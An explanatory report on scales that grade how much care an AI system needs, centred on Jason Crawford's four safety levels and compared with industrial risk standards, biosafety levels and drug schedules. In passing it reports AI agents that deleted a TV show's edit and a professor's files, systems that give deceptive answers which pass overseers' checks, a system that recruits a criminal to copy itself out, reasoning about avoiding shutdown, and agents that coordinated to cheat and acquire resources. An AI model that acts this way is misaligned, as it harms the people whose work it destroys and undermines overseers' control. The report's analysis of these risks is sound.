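# Severity scales for AI risk: how much care is needed before a system can be used safely

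## What does it mean to say that an AI system is safe enough to use?

A severity scale for artificial intelligence (AI) risk sorts AI systems into levels according to the danger they pose. Companies that build AI use such scales to decide which protections a new system needs and who may use it. Governments use them to decide which systems to regulate, and how strictly. Some scales rank systems by the damage they could do, others by their abilities, and others by care, meaning the skill, precautions and good intentions needed to keep the risk of using a system acceptable. The simplest scale of care, which the writer Jason Crawford proposed in 2023, has four levels, from technologies that no one can use safely to technologies with which no one can do serious harm.

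Judging whether an AI system is safe enough to use depends on the idea of acceptable risk, which engineers and regulators developed for power stations, aircraft and household goods long before anyone needed it for AI.

### Acceptable risk

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Likelihood depends on how much people come into contact with the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can then avoid or limit the harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk is small in a guarded plant with trained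 staff and large in a school corridor.

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Some risk, called residual risk, remains after every precaution, so a product is safe if people will accept its residual risk. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from all hazards, and they advise writers to avoid the word where a plainer one will do, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Safety also comes in degrees, which matters for severity scales. EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk* quotes a book by William Lowrance, who inferred this from the fact that risk comes in degrees.

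Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, wrote in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that people live with a risk to secure certain benefits, and in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. The Executive also distinguished "acceptable" risks from "tolerable" ones, which ISO/IEC do not. People take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they keep a tolerable one under review and reduce it further when they can. On that stricter usage, the gravest AI risks could at best be tolerable, since hardly anyone proposes to leave them as they are. From here on, "acceptable" covers both senses, as it does in the looser and more common usage.

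In practice, regulators sort risks into three levels. They refuse a risk that is too great and require no further precaution for one that is very small. Any risk in between must be made as low as reasonably practicable, given the benefits and the cost of reducing it further. Mature industries attach numbers to these levels, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have, on average, one such failure in a century. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

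How much risk people accept depends a good deal on the benefit and on who chose the risk. The Health and Safety Executive put the yearly chance of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100, and the chance of death by lightning at 1 in 10 million. Climbers accept the climbing risk for their own enjoyment. They would not accept nearly as high a risk from a nearby power station, because people demand that the risks others impose on them be far smaller than those they choose. A benefit can make a risk more acceptable without making the activity less dangerous, which is easy to forget when somebody calls a very useful AI system safe.

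The Executive held that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, not to experts alone. In American aviation, a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable from the most capable AI systems, and have seldom put it in numbers. A review of their safety policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level without saying how much risk that was. The reviewers wanted a maximum for each type of risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, such as lives lost or economic damage.

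There is a good reason why such numbers are scarce. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) distinguishes decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, from decisions under uncertainty, where they do not know the probabilities and may not even know the possible outcomes. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat, whose calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be a disaster. Many AI risks are like this. Ziosi and colleagues note, for example, that there are no relevant historical data for estimating the probability that people lose control of an AI system. Hansson's argument supports taking more precautions than a calculation calls for, but because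 any calculation might be wrong, it gives no rule for when to stop adding them.

Many AI developers assess marginal risk rather than absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists because of other available systems. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. For AI, the choice of baseline is a problem. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If every company compares its model with the latest rival model, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

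### Accident, misuse and misalignment

When something is called safe, Hansson also asks what it is safe against. A bridge designer is responsible if the bridge collapses. People also dive from bridges, throw objects at the ships below and commit crimes in the dark corners underneath, but designers have not traditionally been responsible for most of this. Similarly, anyone judging how much care an AI system needs first has to specify what it should be safe against.

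*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts harms partly by which party, if any, has bad intent. In an accident, which the paper calls a mistake, nobody does. In October 2026, Landymore reported such a case at a Swedish reality competition in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools and little human oversight, had reportedly deleted the final cut of the coming season. The agent had access to the production server and nobody was supervising it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

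Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, for example a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking a power grid. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that provides confident answers that pass its overseers' checks, although the system has information that the answers are wrong. They say that the AI "knows" this, but they use the word very broadly, to include biases picked up in training as well as anything resembling a plan.

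Each source of harm calls for different care. Testing, gradual introduction and keeping the system away from extreme stakes all help against accidents, as they do against human error. They don't stop a determined criminal, so a developer also has to control who gets access and watch for abuse. A user's good intentions largely prevent misuse but don't protect against a misaligned system. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and constant monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international scientific assessment of AI safety, instead group unreliable behaviour and loss of control together as "malfunctions". That grouping is too coarse for a scale of care, because a precaution that prevents ordinary errors may do nothing about a system that evades it.

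Real cases can involve more than one of these sources. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. They also recognise a fourth area, structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. No change to one person's behaviour or one system's controls would have prevented these harms. A scale that prescribes careful use does not help much with structural risks, because the harm can occur even when every user is careful.

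### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers train it on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the outputs are good. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so which models count changes as newer ones appear. An AI system is one or more models together with whatever else people need to use them, such as a chat window, a filter on requests, or tools for opening files or browsing the web.

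Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. For this reason, many companies keep the weights on computers they control and offer access online. Customers use a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The company can then refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

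A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users do, restrict some abilities to vetted users, and protect the weights from theft. For ordinary products, ISO/IEC tell designers to remove the hazard first, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For an AI model, removing the hazard would mean deleting the dangerous ability. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this remained technically elusive and might remove too much useful ability as well. So AI developers rely heavily on guards, which ISO/IEC rank second.

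In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the context of use. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures the reader to a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input, so the model could be made to refuse phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

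*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects their blanket conclusion, arguing that some measures work best in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. The reply seems right for a severity scale. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, whatever the context. Their argument is also mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. The disagreement partly reflects two traditions of safety work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on roads with a given layout and speed limit, while people working on frontier AI typically look at dangers beyond any specific application, such as a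 model's ability to evade human control.

Whether a model is safe enough also depends on the stage it has reached. During development, the company trains and tests the model. In internal use, the company's own staff use it for work such as writing software, and outsiders have no access. Release makes it available to others, through an online service or as downloadable weights. The danger can start before release, because a thief can copy the weights of a model that no customer has used, and a misaligned model can act against the company that runs it. Whether a model is safe to develop, safe to use internally and safe to release are therefore separate questions.

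### What a scale can grade

A severity rating measures how bad an outcome would be, from a lost file to mass death. Analysts often combine it with likelihood in a grid called a risk matrix. A capability rating measures what a system can do. Shah and colleagues, for example, plan for AI at the "Exceptional" level of an existing capability scale, meaning it matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A care rating, the subject of this report, measures what people must do, and who they must be, before the risk of using the system is acceptable.

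A system's rating for ability can differ from its rating for the care it needs. A chess program can beat every human player and needs no precautions. Gas can blow up a house, yet untrained people cook with it every day, at a yearly risk of death that the Health and Safety Executive put at about one in a million. They can do so partly because manufacturers and fitters have already taken many of the precautions. A simple task can also need more care than it seems to. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Renumbering pages takes little ability, but the job was risky because the agent had permission to delete files. If there had been a copy the agent couldn't reach, the loss would have been only a nuisance.

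Severity and capability are still usually inputs to a rating of care. A developer imagines a severe harm, identifies the ability that would make it possible, and sets that ability as a capability threshold, which triggers stricter safeguards when a model reaches it. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. This approach is attractive because a company can test an ability before release but cannot observe the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, such a threshold mainly captures the possibility of harm. It often leaves out surrounding conditions, such as how many people are trying to cause the harm, which affect both how likely the harm is and how much care would be enough.

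## What are Jason Crawford's four levels of safety?

Jason Crawford's scale sorts technologies by how much care people must take to use them reasonably safely. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short profile *Jason Crawford*, he founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes a culture of progress, after 18 years as a software engineer, manager and startup founder. Crawford (2023) published the scale on his blog on 28 June 2023. He thought that debates about AI safety often made no progress because the two sides meant different things by "safe".

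The scale applies to any technology. Each level has a definition and a rough rule about who may use the technology, which the newsletter edition of the post, *Levels of safety for AI and other technologies*, gives as follows:

| Crawford level | Definition | Usual rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "So dangerous that no one can use it safely" | A general ban | The worst drugs and chemicals; arguably the deadliest pathogens and weapons |
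| 2 | "Safe only if used very carefully" | Trained professionals only | Running a power plant, flying an airliner, prescribing drugs |
| 3 | "Safe unless used recklessly or maliciously" | Anyone, perhaps with a basic licence or permit | Driving a car, taking prescription drugs |
| 4 | "So safe that no one can cause serious harm with it" | No special measures | Many household goods; whatever passengers may carry onto a plane |

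A higher number means a safer technology. Most AI companies number their levels the other way, so "Crawford level 3" is clearer than "level 3" in a text that uses both kinds of scale.

Drugs appear at three of the four levels. The same pill is at level 2 when a doctor prescribes it and at level 3 when a patient takes it, because the doctor makes the decision that needs expertise and the patient only has to follow instructions. The levels therefore apply to activities more than to objects. Similarly, running a power plant requires trained staff, but anyone can switch on a lamp. Training an AI model, holding its weights and typing a question into a chat window may also be at different levels.

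Crawford calls the scale oversimplified and notes that there could be more than four levels, or a continuous spectrum. By "safe" he means reasonably safe, given the possible harm and a society's general standards. He also says that safety depends on the social system around a technology, including law and culture, and is not inherent in the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar argument about AI models and their context of use.

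How tightly a society regulates something depends on its benefits as well as its safety, so a government could sensibly ban a dangerous toy and license an equally dangerous medicine. But benefits are hard to separate from the safety levels themselves. If "safe" means acceptably safe, and people accept more risk for a greater benefit, then the benefit has already affected the level before anyone decides how to regulate.

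The remaining caveats are about intent. Crawford suggests that accidents and deliberate misuse might need different scales, since a technology's safety level for accidents may not match the security needed to keep it from terrorists. He treats weapons as a special case because their purpose is to cause harm, though some objects, such as knives and arguably guns, have more than one purpose. It is hard to say what using a bomb safely would mean, since a bomb that never goes off by accident is safe for the crew that carries it but is still meant to cause harm.

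### What each level would mean for AI

At level 1, even the most carefully designed AI system would take over the world and kill everyone. Crawford calls this the strongest "doom" position, and its supporters conclude that AI development should stop or pause indefinitely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) hold much the same view of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current methods.

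At level 2, companies could develop AI with reasonable safety, but arguably only a few of them should control it and offer access only through an online service or API. In 2023 Crawford took this to be the position of leading AI companies such as OpenAI. The trained professionals at this level are the company's staff, who test the model, filter requests and watch for abuse, while the users may be millions of ordinary people. The arrangement resembles the power plant and the lamp, and it works only while the public has to go through the company to use the model.

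If AI is at level 3, the biggest risk is a terrorist group or "mad scientist" using it to wreak havoc, perhaps much more than they intended. The usual rule for level 3, a basic licence, seems a poor defence against such people, because a test of competence, like a driving test, doesn't stop competent people who want to hurt others.

Crawford thinks Level 4 would be great but hard to achieve as a property of AI itself. Instead, the world would have to upgrade its security systems until it could withstand whatever people tried to do with AI. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in hospital software is much less dangerous if the hospitals have already fixed them.

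Crawford also notes that people who compare superintelligent AI to a genie imply that it must be at either level 1 or level 4. He does not explain why, but the reasoning is easy to supply. If the genie twists every wish, no wording is careful enough, and nobody can use it safely. If it understands what is good for people and cares about it, it will refuse malicious wishes and correct foolish ones, so nobody can do serious harm with it. In neither case does safety depend on how careful the user is, as it does at levels 2 and 3.

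The comparison leaves out a genie that does exactly what its master means. Such a genie would be at level 3, because it would be harmless with a decent master but disastrous with a tyrant. AI companies are trying to build something fairly close to this, a system that follows its users' intentions within limits, so there is no good reason to rule out the middle levels from the start.

People also misunderstand each other most easily when discussing the middle levels. Crawford imagines one person who says that AI is safe because trained professionals can avoid the known pitfalls and give it carefully balanced rewards, the scores that steer a system's behaviour during training. Another replies that AI is dangerous because a malicious person could do a lot of harm with it. Both are right if AI is at level 2 or 3.

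Crawford's remedy is to draw a line somewhere on the scale and ask whether AI is above or below it. Both people in the example would agree that AI is at level 2 or higher, meaning that at least some people can use it safely, and that it is not at level 4. Any disagreement that remains is real, such as with somebody who puts AI at level 1 and thinks the experts are fooling themselves.

### A more exact model of care

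The four definitions are informal, and a simple model can make them more exact. The model is not Crawford's, and all its numbers are invented.

Let *H* be the expected harm from a system in a year, counted here in deaths. To find it, multiply each possible number of deaths by its probability and add up the results. *H* depends on the care that surrounds the system's use, and the model assumes that more care never increases it. Let *T* be the largest expected harm that people will tolerate. The levels are then:

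- Level 1: *H* is above *T* even with the greatest care that anyone can achieve.
- Level 2: *H* is at or below *T* with the greatest achievable care, but above *T* with ordinary prudence.
- Level 3: *H* is at or below *T* with ordinary prudence, but above *T* when users are reckless or malicious.
- Level 4: *H* is at or below *T* even when users are malicious.

Some users are prudent, some are reckless and some are malicious, so *H* also depends on how many people have access and who they are. For example, a system might be harmless unless its user is malicious. If ten million people use it and one in 100,000 is malicious, there are 100 malicious users. If each has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, the expected toll is 10 deaths per malicious user, or 1,000 in total.

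Now suppose that only 1,000 people may use the system, with the same rate of malice. The expected number of malicious users falls to 0.01, and the expected deaths fall to 0.1. If *T* is one death a year, the limit would be 10,000 users, so the smaller group is acceptable and the larger one is not.

This example shows that a level's usual rule can be wrong for a system that fits the level's definition. The system fits level 3 because it is safe unless somebody uses it recklessly or maliciously, but giving anyone access, the usual rule for level 3, would lead to 1,000 expected deaths. That rule works for cars because one bad driver can kill only a limited number of people. If a single malicious user can kill a thousand, a system that is perfectly safe for honest users may still need the restricted access of level 2.

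Restricting numbers is not the only way to reduce the harm, because the total is a product of four factors:

expected deaths = users × share who are malicious × chance that each succeeds × deaths per success

A company could keep all ten million users and vet them. If vetting turned away 99 of every 100 malicious applicants, the expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to 10. Filters that cut the chance of success from 1% to 0.01% would have the same effect. Together, the two safeguards would bring the total down to 0.1, the same as for the group of 1,000. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Malicious people clever enough to pass the vetting may also be the best at getting around the filters.

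Misalignment can be quite different. Suppose another system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, whoever its users are and whatever they ask for. The expected deaths are 8 million. Vetting users or cutting their number from ten million to 1,000 doesn't change this figure, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. In practice, fewer users might mean fewer running copies and fewer chances for something to go wrong, but a company can also run many copies itself.

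For such a system, the developer's care is what matters. The system is at level 1 unless developers know how to make it trustworthy enough, in which case it could be at level 2. With *T* still at one death a year, the chance of catastrophe would have to be no more than 1 in 8 billion, and no amount of testing could confirm a chance that small. People could choose a larger *T*, but accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would mean tolerating 8 million expected deaths.

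Expected deaths are a crude measure because they equate a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction with the certain deaths of 8 million people. Many would consider extinction far worse, since nobody would survive to rebuild or have children. The model also needs probabilities that nobody may have, as Hansson's distinction between risk and uncertainty suggests. It is still useful for identifying where people disagree. They may differ about *T*, about the share of users who are malicious, or about whether a developer's care has much effect on *H*, and each disagreement would need different evidence to resolve.

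### Crawford's own rating

A week after the first post, Crawford (2023) put AI at "level 2 to 3" in an essay about whether AI systems would seek power. He thought a trained professional could use it safely, and perhaps a prudent layman could too. He added that reckless or malicious use might still carry unacceptable risks.

The essay argued against level 1. People who rate AI at level 1 often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources, avoid shutdown and keep its goals from being changed. For example, a robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail to get the coffee. If the idea is right, even a trivial errand from a decent person could lead a powerful enough system to seize control.

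Crawford found neither a strong theoretical nor a strong empirical basis for power-seeking in AI systems, though he accepted that they exploit loopholes in their instructions. One simulated robot, rewarded for the height of a Lego block's bottom face, flipped the block over instead of stacking it. In an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to lock away boxes and ramps. Another researcher had interpreted this as a sign that AI would try to acquire resources, but Crawford pointed out that the hiders left the ramps alone until the seekers learned to use them. He also cited tests in which evaluators found early versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, ineffective at acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

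Crawford thought an innocent goal would become dangerous only under extreme optimisation pressure, where a system goes to any length for a tiny improvement in its chance of success. He argued that nobody has an economic reason to build a paperclip machine that checks its paperclips forever. One reader objected that developers cannot shape an AI's motivations precisely, so a system might end up with an absurd aim that no customer wanted and then apply the extreme optimisation pressure itself. The objection seems strong, because companies' intentions are good evidence of what they will get only if they can control the result.

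Part of the essay is also out of date. Crawford wrote in 2023 that power-seeking AI was only a thought experiment, but Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe groups of AI agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This doesn't show that AI is at level 1, because better precautions might have prevented this behavior.

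Crawford described level 1 as the view that no one can use AI safely "today", until researchers discover new ways to align its goals. A reader found the word "today" confusing, since the fear of extinction is about future systems, and added that very few people think the problem is impossible even in principle. It helps with both points to give a rating two dates, one for the system and one for the methods available to control it. A system built in 2030 might be at level 1 with the methods of 2026 and at level 2 with better ones. Most people who put advanced AI at level 1 seem to mean something like this, not that it must stay there forever.

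In a discussion of a draft of the essay, Crawford told another reader that he was asking only whether a prudent professional who followed best practices could use AI safely. He took no strong position on what terrorists might do with it or what would happen if everyone had the model weights. The other reader replied that the possibility of safe use would not be nearly enough. People would also have to know how to use AI safely, accept a possibly very large loss of performance, and make sure that nobody else took a less careful route. Crawford was asking how much care would be enough, while the other reader was asking whether people would take it, a confusion the scale was meant to clear up.

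The scale covers only the first of these. Flying is at level 2, and it goes well because airlines actually train their pilots, under rules they can't drop to save money. A level 2 technology could still end in catastrophe if AI companies were racing each other and skipping precautions. Another commenter on the essay went further and expected human extinction even if technical progress moved powerful AI from level 1 to level 2 or 3.

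In notes published on his blog, *The Roots of Progress*, in February 2026, Crawford returned to misalignment while commenting on research from Anthropic. The research suggested that the failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Crawford agreed that people had underrated the accident scenario, but did not think this made the classic misalignment scenario any less worrying. Developers are rapidly making AI more coherent, he wrote, and a more coherent system is better able to pursue the wrong goal. He did not give AI a new level, though he took misalignment more seriously than he had in his 2023 essay.

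### Problems with a single scale

A single scale from 1 to 4 combines the risk of accidents with the risk of misuse. An AI system that designs toxic chemicals without making mistakes would rate well for accidents and badly for misuse. An agent that tidies files might do the opposite, since it would be no use to a terrorist but could delete a year's work by mistake. Both systems could be rated at the same level, even though the first calls for background checks on users and the second for backups.

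Separate ratings for accident, misuse and misalignment would solve this, but a system could pass all three and still be too dangerous overall. If *T* is again one expected death a year and each source of harm contributes 0.4, each passes separately, but the total of 1.2 exceeds *T*. A precaution against one source of harm can also increase another. Publishing a model's weights, for example, lets outside researchers study it for faults but also lets criminals remove its safeguards. So the assumption that more care never increases harm holds only if "care" means the right mixture of precautions, and people disagree about what that is.

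"AI" also covers many technologies. A chess program is at level 4 by any standard, but an agent that can write software and break into computers may not be. Even one model may need several ratings, because people can do different things with a filtered chat service than with a downloadable file of weights. Crawford wrote that anything allowed on an aeroplane is certainly level 4. This test works for scissors but not for software, because airport security mainly checks what a person could do to the plane. Passengers may carry laptops, which can hold model weights or connect to a powerful AI system elsewhere.

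A technology's safety record can mislead a rater because it partly reflects the care people already take. Crawford counts law and culture as part of what makes a technology safe, and strict rules are one reason airliners seldom crash. Somebody could look at that record, conclude that flying is very safe, and propose to let anyone fly a plane. To avoid this mistake, a rater has to separate the care that the scale measures, such as pilot training, from conditions that would exist without it, such as hospitals and police.

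The level can change as those surroundings change. In the same February 2026 notes, Crawford shared a post by the AI policy researcher Séb Krier, who called for wider improvements in society's defences, such as isolating critical infrastructure from other networks, automating the testing of software patches and monitoring wastewater for disease. If the 1,000 deaths in the model come from an outbreak, and early detection reduces them to 10, the expected deaths among ten million users also fall from 1,000 to 10, without any change to the AI system.

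A model's level can also get worse. For example, cheaper laboratory equipment might raise a malicious user's chance of success from 1% to 10%. Expected deaths among 10,000 users, the largest acceptable group in the example, would then rise from one a year to ten. A company that runs its model as an online service can respond by tightening access, but one that has released the weights cannot. Before releasing them, it therefore needs to be confident that the model will still be safe when tools are better and defences are perhaps worse.

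## How do laws and safety standards grade the care a hazard needs?

Regulators were grading hazards by the care they need long before Crawford proposed his scale. Biologists grade microbes this way, governments grade drugs, and engineers grade the devices that prevent explosions in chemical plants. Each system has a step between identifying a danger and setting a rule, and that step differs from system to system.

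### Biosafety levels

Biologists use two scales. The first sorts organisms into risk groups, numbered 1 to 4, by how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Organisms in group 1 don't normally make healthy adults ill. Group 4 includes Marburg virus, which has killed most of the people known to have caught it.

Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, grade the laboratory. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define them in the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. At level 1, students can work at an open bench if they wash their hands and don't eat there. Level 2 adds trained staff, restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that might throw infectious droplets into the air. At level 3, staff handle the organism only inside such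 cabinets, behind two sets of doors, and air flows into the laboratory, not out of it. Level 4 requires filters on the exhaust air, a shower on the way out, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

An organism's risk group and the biosafety level of the laboratory that handles it often match, but they don't have to. Tuberculosis bacteria are in risk group 3. A hospital laboratory can do simple tests on a patient's sample at level 2, while a laboratory that grows the bacteria in bulk needs level 3, because there are far more of them and they can get into the air. To choose the level, somebody has to assess the procedure, the quantity of the organism and the experience of the staff.

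People often skip that assessment and assume that an organism in risk group 3 always needs a level 3 laboratory. Partly for this reason, the World Health Organization dropped the four numbered levels from its laboratory manual in 2020. The new edition sets core requirements for every laboratory and adds heightened or maximum measures where the assessment shows they are needed.

AI companies face a similar choice. A capability threshold describes what a model could do, so it resembles a risk group, while a set of safeguards resembles a biosafety level. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, and in both systems higher numbers mean stricter safeguards. The tuberculosis example suggests that one model could reasonably need different safeguards for different work.

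Biosafety levels mainly protect against accidents. A level 4 laboratory keeps Marburg virus away from its staff and neighbours, but its containment does little to stop a trained scientist who works there from stealing a sample. The American government therefore runs a second system for the most dangerous organisms and toxins. It requires laboratories to register and their staff to pass a security check. Biologists have in effect adopted separate scales for accidents and misuse, which Crawford suspected might be needed.

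### Drug schedules

American drug law contains a test very similar to the one that separates Crawford levels 1 and 2. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and Schedule I is the strictest. A drug belongs there if it has a high potential for abuse, has no accepted medical use in the United States, and lacks accepted safety for use under medical supervision. The last condition means roughly that even a trained professional cannot make the drug safe.

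Drugs in Schedule II also have a high potential for abuse and can cause severe dependence, but they have an accepted medical use. Doctors can prescribe them, but pharmacists may not refill the prescriptions. Schedules III to V cover drugs with progressively less potential for abuse, and the rules loosen accordingly.

The American drug schedules depend on whether a drug's medical use is accepted, so their order doesn't match how easily the drugs kill. Fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, is roughly 50 times as potent as heroin, but it is in Schedule II because anaesthetists use it every day. Heroin is in the stricter Schedule I, although British doctors prescribe it for severe pain under the name diamorphine, so a careful doctor can evidently use it with reasonable safety. Acceptance depends on a country's medical customs and regulators as well as on the drug.

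Moving a drug out of the top schedule can also be hard. In 1988 Francis Young, an administrative law judge at the Drug Enforcement Administration, found that doctors could safely supervise the use of cannabis and recommended moving it to Schedule II. The head of the agency rejected the recommendation the following year. Researchers who want to study a Schedule I drug need a special registration and secure storage, which slows the studies that might justify moving it. A ban on a class of AI systems could be hard to lift for the same reason if it also stopped the research that would show how to use them safely.

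### How well legal grades track harm

Britain sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. *Drug harms in the UK*, a 2010 *Lancet* paper by David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips, compared the classes with expert ratings of harm. In October 2009, the home secretary had dismissed Nutt as chair of the government's drugs advisory council because he criticised government policy. Nutt then founded the independent committee that produced the ratings.

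Members of the committee and two outside specialists met for a one-day workshop. They scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine of them for harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven for harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. On each criterion the most harmful drug scored 100, and a drug with a score of 50 was half as harmful. The group then gave each criterion a weight, according to how much harm separated the worst drug from none at all and how much that difference mattered. The weights added up to 1, and a drug's total was:

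total harm = sum over the 16 criteria of (weight × score)

Alcohol scored highest for harm, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Methamphetamine scored 33, powder cocaine 27, tobacco 26 and cannabis 20. Ecstasy scored 9, LSD 7 and magic mushrooms 6, near the bottom, but all three were in Class A with heroin. Alcohol and tobacco were in no class. Imperial College London's *Alcohol most harmful drug based on multicriteria analysis* reported almost no relation between the scores and the legal classes. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

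A 2007 study by Nutt and colleagues had already found a low correlation, according to *Innovative approach to assessing drug harms has major impact on government policy*, an account of the research written for the Research Excellence Framework, an official assessment of British universities.

Alcohol accounts for much of the mismatch. Counting Class A as 3, B as 2, C as 1 and unclassified drugs as 0, the published scores for the other 19 drugs correlate with their class at about 0.35, so legal class is only weakly related to harm among them. The law differs most from the experts' view on alcohol, which was part of British life long before there were drug laws. More recent government decisions have also influenced the classes. Cannabis moved down to Class C in 2004 and back up to Class B in 2009, the second time against the advice of the government's own council.

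Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson criticized this kind of ranking in the journal *Addiction* in 2011. They argued that no single number can sum up a drug's harms, and that even a correct ranking would not show how the law should classify drugs. A government needs to know what a change in the law would do, and a ranking only measures how much harm each drug does now.

Other critics pointed out that the scores mix the effects of a drug with the effects of its legal status. Alcohol does so much harm to others partly because so many people drink, and heroin users often die because they don't know the strength of an illegal dose. Nutt, King and Phillips acknowledged that availability and legal status affect many of the harms. Crawford's levels have the same problem, since a technology's record partly reflects the care that people already take.

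The weights were also a matter of judgement, but the top of the ranking didn't depend on them much. Harm to users had 46% of the total weight, and that share would have had to rise to nearly 70% before crack overtook alcohol.

The critics seem right that the scores can't be converted directly into penalties. But the law ranks drugs in classes anyway, without reasons that anyone could check. A reader who disagrees with the 2010 scores can change a weight and see how the results change.

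### Safety integrity levels

Engineers have gone furthest in attaching numbers to their grades. The standard IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and programmable safety equipment, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the flow before a tank bursts. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. A level applies to one safety function, not to the tank or the chemical inside it, and sets how often the function may fail:

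| Level | Function needed at most once a year: probability of failure when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

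Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and people will tolerate a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The cut-off may fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which makes it a SIL 3 function. If the tank also has a separate relief valve that fails one time in 100, the cut-off is needed only once in 1,000 years. It may then fail one time in 20, so SIL 1 is enough.

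The tank is equally dangerous in both cases. The level measures the gap between the risk that remains without the device and the risk that people will tolerate, so every other precaution lowers the level. In the previous section's model, engineers start with *T*, the tolerable harm, and work out how much each safeguard must contribute to bring *H* below it. They also have to check that the safeguards are independent, because a power cut that disabled both the valve and the cut-off would invalidate the calculation.

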